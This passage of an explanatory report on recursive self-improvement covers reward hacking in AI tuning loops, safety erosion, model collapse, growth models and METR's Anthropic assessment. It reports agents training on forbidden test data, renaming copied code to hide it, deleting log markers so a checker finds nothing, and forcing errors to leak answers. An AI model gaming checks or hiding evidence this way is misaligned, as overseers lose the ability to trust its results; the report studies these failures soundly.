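A later paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), takes a more direct approach by estimating and penalising the changes a recommender would cause in its users. More recent experiments compare language-model agents that can keep memories, tools or new weights from one task to the next with systems that can't, though they don't repeat the 2020 tests.

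### Raising the score the wrong way

An AI agent that tunes a model can exploit flaws in its scoring that a search over learning rates would never reach. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small language model, a benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours with one graphics chip. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test questions. Another language model checked the runs, and any it flagged received the untrained model's score.

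In an extended round of testing, the checker flagged 23 uses of test data by five agents. Some loaded the entire test set as training data. Others copied test questions into files of supposedly synthetic examples, and in one case Claude Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in the copied questions, which made the copying harder to see.

Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 23.2 percent, and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues think this suggests that more capable agents find more ways around the rules. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6 percent and had no flags, so more capable agents don't always break the rules more often.

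GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on a benchmark's test questions, apparently by mistake, because a section of the benchmark's files labelled them as training data and it did not notice the error. A loop that kept the highest-scoring model would keep the resulting model too, whether the tuner had cheated or been misled by the label.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how well inflated scores carry over to new data. They gave seven agents prediction tasks with a public test score and kept a second test set hidden. In one task, many rows came from the same source, such as a user or a device. Because the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, an agent could look up a source's usual value instead of learning the general pattern. The hidden set contained only new sources, which had no past values to look up.

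The final solution exploited a shortcut in 57.1 percent of runs overall and in 82.5 percent of runs on that task. A warning in the prompt lowered the overall rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. These figures include solutions that came to rely on a flaw through ordinary optimisation, but most agents had recognised the shortcut in the large majority of clear cases.

In another task, the answers were coin flips, so no legitimate method could be expected to score above 50 percent. The smallest version had 20 public test rows, and the best of 100 random guessers would be expected to get about 77 percent of them right. On the largest version, with 20,000 rows, the best would be expected to get about 51 percent. A larger test set nearly eliminates this luck, but it doesn't address the shared sources in the other task, where the exploit rate stayed high on large datasets.

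Prasad and colleagues also ran Karpathy's autoresearch with five agents and saw no clear cheating, even when they set targets that the agents could not reach. They credit autoresearch's clear instructions and strict routine of logging every experiment and dropping those that don't help. They tried few runs, so the result shows that score-gaming can be avoided but doesn't show how rare it is.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe using a self-improving loop to try to stop a language model from reporting the results of tools it had not run. They checked for such reports by searching the logs for certain markers. One version of the agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two rewrites because it no longer recorded the markers, so the check had nothing to detect. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the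 agents, and they report that such gaming was more frequent when they did not hide it.

The blog post *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a similar case from the Meta-Agent Challenge, a test in which agents build other agents. One agent wrote a program designed to fail so that the error messages would reveal the answers.

### Losing what the score leaves out

A loop can also wear away behavior its score doesn't measure. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a score for solving programming problems doesn't reward refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training survives when systems improve themselves.

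They measured how often agents refused to write harmful code before and after self-improvement, and again after a simple attempt at repair:

| What the loop changed | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's memory of useful strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| The workflow of a group of agents | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The new workflow produced three answers and combined them, favouring the more detailed ones. That is probably an advantage for an ordinary programming task, but the most detailed answer to a harmful request can be the most dangerous one. The repair was an added instruction to consider safety or, in the coding agent's case, to treat memories as references rather than rules.

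Models that trained on tasks they had made up also became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training then raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, which was still below its rate before it trained on its own tasks.

Memory can instead cause a sudden change in an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much worse. A single incident seems to have triggered the change. In the preceding rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings.

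*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) ran personal assistants in pairs to separate the effect of self-improvement from the model's ordinary faults. In each pair, one assistant could revise its instructions, memory rules or tools during a series of everyday tasks, and the other could not. The researchers then stopped the revisions and gave both assistants new tasks that they could complete safely.

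Self-improvement raised the share of completed tasks from 35.7 to 47.2 percent. To test safety, the researchers searched for tasks on which only the revised assistant would fail. The revised assistants failed 43.9 percent of the resulting tests and the fixed ones failed none, but this contrast is misleading on its own because of how the tasks were chosen. Across every task tried during the search, the revised assistants failed 32 percent and the fixed ones 24 percent. Even these rates come from a search for failures, so they can't show how often failures occur in normal use.

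The individual failures show how an error becomes part of a system. One assistant wrote itself a tool that hid private details only when that option was switched on, though hiding them should have been the default. Any later task that used the tool could expose those details, even if the assistant made no new mistake in its reasoning. A monitor that read one model's reasoning prevented 56 of 79 harmful outputs, but it did much worse when the fault was in a tool than when it was in the instructions or the memory.

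### Training on a model's own output

Errors can build up even when nothing selects for a high score. If a model learns from text or pictures that an earlier model produced, it also learns that model's mistakes. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the result model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) defines it as a progressive loss of quality and diversity over successive generations of models, until the outputs are uniform and often meaningless.

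A bell curve is about the simplest possible model. Suppose the real data have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The first model estimates the mean from 100 real examples and is typically wrong by 0.1. It then generates 100 examples, from which the second model estimates the mean, and so on. Every generation adds its own sampling error to the one it inherited. If the spread stays fixed at 1, the typical error in the mean is:

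| What each generation learns from | After 10 generations | After 100 | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 0.32 | 1.00 | None |
| The same, with 1% new real data | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| The same, with 10% new real data | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| All earlier data, including the original real data | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

In the first row, the carry-over is 1, so the error grows without limit. New real data reduce the carry-over to 0.99 or 0.9. In the last row, each new batch is a smaller part of a growing collection, so it moves the mean less.

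With the usual estimate from 100 examples, the variance on average shrinks by 1 percent per generation and falls to 37 percent of its original value after 100 generations. Rare examples disappear first, and later models can't recover them because they are missing from the training data.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for bell curves when each generation's output replaces the real data, and adds that even 1 percent of real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse in larger models typically appears within a few generations if each generation includes too little new real data.

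Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training stays stable if the first model is accurate and the share of real data remains high. It also cites work in which collapse persists despite mixing in real data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. Researchers may disagree partly because they define collapse differently. With 1 percent real data, the error in the table stops growing, but only after reaching seven times its first-generation level.

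### What keeps a loop on course

Fresh data lowers the carry-over if it really comes from outside the loop and enters in every generation. Clicks on a recommender's own suggestions don't qualify, and neither does web text that an earlier model wrote. Old data can also help. Pope cites researchers at Meta who preserved nearly all of a model's earlier abilities by mixing in 1 percent of the earlier training data. But if the model chooses which old examples to keep, its biases can influence that choice and grow. More data also won't correct a reward for the wrong thing.

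A loop can also do well on mostly synthetic data if something reliable checks the data, as tests can check computer code. *SynthSentry* (2026) lists several such methods and notes that each assumes the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has correct labels. A company that collects text from the web may meet none of these conditions.

Held-out evaluators, which the search never uses, can measure how much of a gain is real. New questions of the same kind are enough to reveal fresh error, but revealing inherited error takes an evaluator with different faults, such as a viewer survey when the loop has been maximising clicks. In one demanding test of this sort, the best agent from a Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, solved 28.9 percent of the tasks in Polyglot, which the run had never used. The starting agent solved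 14.2 percent, so much of the improvement was general.

A held-out test gives less protection each time someone uses its result to decide what to keep. If a team runs 100 searches and releases the model with the best held-out score, that score has also been selected as the best of 100, so the team needs another test. The test gives no protection against an agent that can edit the evaluator or remove the evidence the evaluator relies on.

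Limits on change keep a new version of a model close to an earlier one. One method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that matter most for tasks the model has already learned. Pope thinks such penalties are promising for repeated self-training but is unsure how well they suit language models.

If the limit lets each generation differ from the previous one by 1 percent, a quantity can still grow to 2.7 times its original value in 100 generations. A limit measured from the original version stops this, but it also blocks large improvements and is only useful if the original was good. Limits on the size of changes also don't prevent small changes with large effects, such as the one to the privacy setting in the assistant's tool.

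Early stopping ends the search while the true value is still high. It works if that value rises before it falls and an independent measure can show where it turns, as in this invented example:

| Rounds | Score used by the loop | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 68 |
| 10 | 78 | 72 |
| 15 | 84 | 71 |
| 20 | 89 | 65 |

The loop's own score gives the team no reason to stop, but the independent measure suggests going back to the version from round 10. The one-point difference between rounds 10 and 15 could be chance, though, and the decline is clear only at round 20. The team therefore has to keep earlier versions.

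Early stopping works better against a gradual decline, like the one Shao and colleagues saw in self-training, than against a sudden change, like the one in their customer-service agent. A check every ten rounds would have found that problem up to ten rounds late, after customers had dealt with the changed agent. The check also needs enough test questions. With ten, as in that experiment, an agent that misbehaves a fifth of the time has about a one in ten chance of passing them all.

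## Whether the improvement compounds or levels off

A loop that still serves its intended purpose can accelerate out of control if each improvement makes the next one larger or quicker to find. It can also run out of improvements and level off. The outcome depends on how the gain from each cycle compares with the gain from the previous one.

### The gain ratio

The gain ratio, k, is one cycle's improvement divided by the previous cycle's. Improvements multiply, so they are easier to measure as logarithms, which can be added. A system that becomes 10.5 percent better has a logarithmic gain of 0.10. Two such gains add up to 0.20, or a factor of 1.22.

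If the first gain is g and k stays the same, then:

total gain = g + g × k + g × k² + … = g / (1 − k), as long as k is below 1

With a first gain of 0.10 and a ratio of 0.8, the next gains are 0.08 and 0.064. All the gains together come to 0.50, so the system never becomes more than about 1.65 times as good as it was at the start. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. With the same first gain, the system improves by these factors:

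| Gain ratio k | After 10 cycles | After 20 cycles | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| 0.95 | 2.23 | 3.61 | 7.39 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | None |
| 1.1 | 4.92 | 307 | None |

A few cycles are not enough to tell which row a loop belongs to. After five cycles, a loop with a ratio of 0.95 has improved its system by a factor of 1.57, and one with a ratio of 1.05 by a factor of 1.74. Only the first loop will level off, but measurement error could easily hide the difference between 1.57 and 1.74.

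The gain ratio also leaves out time. Suppose each gain is 0.9 times the last but takes only 0.8 times as long to achieve. Progress per week then rises by an eighth with every cycle, although the combined gains can't exceed a factor of 2.7. If the first cycle takes ten weeks, the whole series takes 50. Someone watching halfway through would see progress accelerating, even though the loop would stop improving about 25 weeks later.

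### Tuning a fixed list of settings

A tuner that chooses from a fixed list of settings can improve a model only up to a limit, because some combination on the list is the best one. Once the tuner finds it, the gains stop. A better tuner would only find it in fewer trials, so even a tuner that improved itself after every round could not raise the limit.

Gains become rare long before that. In random search, the latest trial is no more likely than any earlier one to be the best so far, so the chance that trial number n sets a record is 1 in n. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records, counting the first trial as one:

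| Trials | Time at five minutes each | Expected records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 hours | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 days | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 35 days | 9.8 |

In random search, each tenfold increase in computing yields about 2.3 more records, meaning trials that beat every earlier one. Bayesian optimisation and AI agents usually pick better trials than random search does, but every trial still requires a training run.

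Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, measured how a search by AI agents slows down. Two agents, one running on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days to find the best way to detect collisions in dashcam videos. They could choose among six pretrained networks for processing the images, five designs for following events over time, and various training settings. These options made 108,000 combinations, not counting continuous settings such as the learning rate.

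Li fitted this curve to the best score so far:

best score after N experiments = a − b × N^(−c)

Here a is the level the search approaches, b is the initial gap, and c determines how fast the gap closes. For the 3,003 experiments run after the last major bug fix, c was 0.11. At that value, halving the remaining gap takes about 545 times as many experiments.

The real search at first improved somewhat faster than the curve. Between 50 and 500 experiments, the score rose from 0.9852 to 0.9901, out of a maximum of 1. That closed a third of the gap to a perfect score, compared with about a fifth on the curve. The top design in Li's list of the best designs scores only 0.9245, so the scores are a better guide to how the search slowed down than to how well the detector works.

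For comparison, Li trained 172 models with randomly chosen settings. This random search reached 0.9648 after 50 experiments, well below the agents' score. The agents' knowledge of machine learning gave them a much better start, but they still had diminishing returns. Li attributes the agents' slow progress to their exploration of many different designs.

The choice of architecture explained 94 percent of the variation in scores, and settings within an architecture, such as the learning rate, explained 6 percent. On a second set of collision videos, architecture explained 75 percent. A tuner that could change only settings like the learning rate would have had little to gain.

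Over the whole 27 days, most of the improvement came from fixing four bugs in the software that ran the experiments. The best score jumped after each fix, and then the search went back to making small gains. None of the 108,000 combinations on the list would have fixed those bugs.

### Tuning as one part of research

Even perfect tuning would speed up only part of a research project. Researchers also have to find a problem, collect data, write software and work out what the results mean. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about computers with several processors, which is now called Amdahl's law. If a task takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then:

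overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

| Share of research time | Speed-up if that part is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 100 |

If tuning takes a tenth of researchers' time, a perfect tuner can make research at most 11 percent faster. Large gains require automating nearly all research work, and automating the last few percent increases speed the most.

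In practice, researchers do more of a task when it becomes quicker, whereas the law assumes that their mix of work stays the same. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI assistance. The extra experiments have some value, so the benefit can exceed what the law gives for the old mix of tasks.

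Kwa (2026) used several economic models to estimate the benefit from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer. Coding is only part of the job, so research output should grow less than the amount of code. But if the code is as good as before, all the models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa calls this a personal opinion that others at the evaluation group METR do not share.

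### When the tuner can invent new methods

A tuner that can invent optimisers, architectures and training methods isn't restricted to a fixed list of options, so nobody knows where its limit is. People have been inventing such methods for years without running out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 per year. But over the same period, companies hired many more researchers and bought many more chips.

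To separate the effect of more research from the effect of ideas getting harder to find, economists use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency. When A doubles, a company needs half as much computing to train a model of the same ability.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is research effort, whether it comes from people or from AI.
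- c is a constant that depends on the units. It has nothing to do with the c in Li's curve.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, it raises the speed by only 41 percent, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

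With a fixed research staff and β = 0.6, every doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a third. Progress continues but keeps slowing, which is why research in most fields needs more and more people.

Automation changes this if AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the equation, and dividing by A to get the percentage growth rate, gives:

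growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If the two are equal, A grows at a steady percentage rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows down even though AI does all the research. Here is an example with λ = 0.8 and a first doubling that takes a year:

| β | λ/β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months |
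| 0.8 | 1.00 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months |

In the last row, each doubling takes so much less time than the one before that infinitely many fit into less than eight years. No real system can double infinitely many times, so something the equation leaves out would have to stop the process first.

The total in the first row has no ceiling, unlike that of a loop with a constant gain ratio below 1. The gain per year keeps shrinking, but the gain ratio rises gradually towards 1. For example, the series 0.10, 0.05, 0.033, 0.025 and so on adds up to 0.52 after 100 cycles and would eventually pass any limit, though only after an enormous number of cycles.

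As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the intelligence explosion that Good predicted may therefore not happen if ideas get harder to find quickly enough.

### Estimates of the ratio

The ratio λ/β is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If the ratio is above 1, each round of progress produces more automated research than the next round requires.

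Researchers have tried to estimate from the history of software whether improvement compounds or levels off. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies, by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025). Both found that software progress does not speed up when research effort stays the same. Acceleration would therefore need some further feedback, such as AI doing research. Eth and Davidson also worked out the conditions for an explosion once AI has automated all AI research.

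In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard model treats research effort as a single quantity. On that assumption, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore treats efficiency and capability as separate kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

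In this model, an explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to take over more research tasks. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do some of the tasks, the people doing those tasks limit the overall pace, much as in Amdahl's law. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more work. AI research never has to become fully automatic, though, as long as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how far progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another, halving that share raises the limit on research output almost sixfold.

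Each kind of progress has its own version of the ratio, and both must be above 1:

| Kind of progress | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

The efficiency ratio is the closest equivalent of λ/β, and it is barely above 1. Tadepalli ran many simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity from its likely range, and 49 percent led to an explosion. That share was zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten, so better data on this rate would do more to settle the question than better data on everything else in the model.

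The 49 percent figure leaves out some obstacles, because the model counts only the computing that runs AI researchers and ignores the computing needed to train new models or test ideas. The model also estimates capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months on METR's tests, and assumes that AI research tasks follow a particular statistical pattern.

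In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, and calculated that each one-point rise would have to increase the productivity of AI research by 15 percent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggested an increase of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. On these figures, AI was not yet increasing research productivity enough to sustain the acceleration, but the researchers call the calculation rough and say the benefit per point has been rising.

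### Whether computing holds research back

AI researchers need computing power to test ideas, and automating research doesn't create more chips. If every idea needs a large experiment, a company with a hundred times as many automated researchers may just have more experiments waiting to run.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In the following example, research labour and computing matter equally at first. The company then gets 100 times as much labour but no more computing:

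| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

At σ = 0, labour and computing are useful only in fixed proportions. At σ = 0.5, output can at most double, however much labour the company adds. At σ = 2, clever researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing smaller experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, and their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and computing are good substitutes, so a shortage of computing need not prevent an explosion. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the scale of the largest models, σ is about zero, so progress couldn't explode unless computing grew too. They had little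 data, especially on how much computing the companies use for research and what they pay their staff.

The dispute is over whether small experiments predict the results of larger ones well enough. Sometimes they do, as when Zhou and colleagues found a learning rate for a model with 12 billion weights by extrapolating from much smaller models. But small experiments can also mislead. Chen and colleagues found that a program tuned in ten-minute trials did worse than the original in an hour-long run. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can train more models of a given ability. This helps less if the experiments that matter are always those on the newest and largest models.

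Cunningham and colleagues identify several possible bottlenecks, including computing power for experiments. High-quality data could run short, and so could people if AI still lacks the judgement to choose good research directions. Higher revenue from AI could pay for more chips and data, but building data centres takes much longer than copying software.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The models above infer the pace of research from public data, but in 2026 METR studied it from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff there between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its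 models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

METR based its main public estimate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including unreleased models. The day a model became available to most employees was a useful date, since the model could then start helping with research. METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025.

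The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other analyses, such as ones with different assumptions about how benchmark task difficulty varies, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

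From all the evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement applies to clearly defined tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems could become much better at such tasks without a similar improvement in broader work. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks have the same problem, because its models get close to full marks on more and more of them.

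METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, so if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but it is much less sure about the 80 percent. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

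Readers can't check much of this. Besides its estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, METR saw other important measures, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted, saying they could help competitors go faster. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

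The figure of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold. The current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, defines acceleration as dramatic when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

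### What a doubled pace implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by far more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress comes both from better software and from companies training each model with more computing power than the last. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

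Better software in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that σ is 1. Output then rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to speed researchers up more and more to sustain the doubled pace for months. Cotra's rough guess is that they now need a tenfold speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times. METR treats those polls as very loose evidence, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

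The same reasoning applies to the dispute about computing. If σ were near zero, extra research labour would be nearly useless without more computing for experiments, and AI could hardly have doubled the pace. So if METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate of σ is probably too low for the past year. But computing could still become a bottleneck later, when automated researchers have more ideas than the chips can test. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

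The pace of progress can double without continuing to compound. In the growth model, a single large increase in research effort makes efficiency grow faster, but if effort then stays at its new level, growth slows again as ideas get harder to find. The improvement compounds only if better models keep increasing research effort by enough to more than offset that slowdown. METR compared one period with another, so its estimate is consistent with a lasting acceleration, a new steady pace or the start of a slowdown. The test for self-sustaining growth also requires staff and computing power to stay fixed, but Anthropic was hiring and adding computing power throughout.

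Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs of such contributions. Models were also close to chance at choosing between safety projects when Wang reran the TASTE test in November. If people still have to do these parts of the work, Amdahl's law limits how much automating the rest can speed up research.

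Two measurements would narrow the uncertainty considerably. The first is how fast software efficiency is improving inside the leading companies. Tadepalli's result is most sensitive to this rate. METR has seen estimates of it at Anthropic, but the company redacted them along with other evidence. The second is how the companies divide their research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, which Cunningham and colleagues have asked them to publish.

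## Whether the runaway argument can do without agency

The claim that a tuning loop could run away even if nothing in it has goals of its own rests on four premises:

1. The output of each cycle feeds into the next.
2. Selection amplifies whatever raises the score.
3. The amplification is stronger than whatever damps it.
4. No effective check interrupts the process.

If all four hold, and go on holding, the process runs away. None of them mentions a goal.

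A howling microphone shows that a runaway argument can work without agency. The microphone picks up a sound, the amplifier strengthens it, and the loudspeaker sends it back to the microphone. If each trip makes the sound 1.1 times as strong, it is 117 times as strong after 50 trips, which take half a second when the loudspeaker is 3.4 metres from the microphone. If the factor is 0.9, the sound has almost vanished after 50 trips. The room and the equipment strengthen some pitches more than others, so one pitch soon drowns out the rest. The howl grows until the amplifier reaches its maximum output or somebody turns down the volume.

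In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares a closed loop of AI agents to microphone feedback, but expects the loop to produce noise rather than an explosion of intelligence. The comparison supports what this report calls runaway drift and counts against runaway growth, so the premises need testing separately for each.

### Testing the premises

Drift requires only that each version inherit something from the last, such as its weights, its training text or its scoring rule. Many loops already work this way. Growth also requires the improved system to do some of the improving. Autoresearch doesn't meet this requirement, but the use of agents to build new models at OpenAI and Anthropic comes closer. Drexler's essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a less direct route, in which cheaper hyperparameter searches, faster training and better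 records of experiments speed up AI research, including research on those tools.

There is strong evidence that selection amplifies errors. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, gave a perfect score to an agent that had merely stopped recording the markers its checker looked for. Drift can happen even without selection, as when models train only on the output of earlier models. Growth requires selection to favour the ability to make further improvements, which a high score on other work doesn't guarantee. AIDE²'s improved agent did about as well as the hand-built one when it took over rewriting research agents.

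Drift also requires less amplification than growth. Errors that carry over in full accumulate even if each cycle adds no more than the last, whereas growth sustains itself only if improvements keep pace with the rising difficulty of finding new ones. Tadepalli estimates from simulations that the chance of an explosion is about even. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It argues that adding computing power and agents also adds repetition and waste, and that progress will probably be closer to linear than exponential.

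Drift can also stop growth. If a loop learns to exploit errors in its score, its successors may be no better at research, and the improvement ends. But drift stops growth only if it damages the abilities the loop relies on. A model can come to refuse fewer harmful requests and still write better training code. In the SEABench experiment, self-improving assistants completed more ordinary tasks and also failed more safety tests.

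An effective check depends on the people overseeing the loop. A reviewer who reads only the score will miss drift that raises it. Rapid growth is easier to notice but leaves less time to respond.

### Three definitions of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can treat a system as an agent when doing so helps us understand and predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. For example, we can predict a chess program's next move far more easily by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by working from a description of its circuits. The program can count as an agent in this sense without containing anything that resembles a human desire.

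A stricter definition requires the system to have a goal and pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what people or a training process have optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer looked for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how it works internally, so its behaviour alone can't settle the question.

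Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a causal test. Under this test, a system is an agent if it would adapt its way of acting when its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse ends up in the square it chose 75 percent of the time and slips into the other one 25 percent of the time:

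chance of cheese when it goes right = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

chance of cheese when it goes left = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips into the wrong square 75 percent of the time. Going left then gives a 70 percent chance of cheese. A mouse that learns about the change and starts going left passes the test, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

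The result can depend on whether the test includes the process that created the system. If somebody replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process pass together. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the trained model generally isn't once its weights are frozen.

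*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the causal definition by also requiring a system to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. It notes that AI researchers generally use "agency" more loosely than people who study human behaviour do.

### Four test cases

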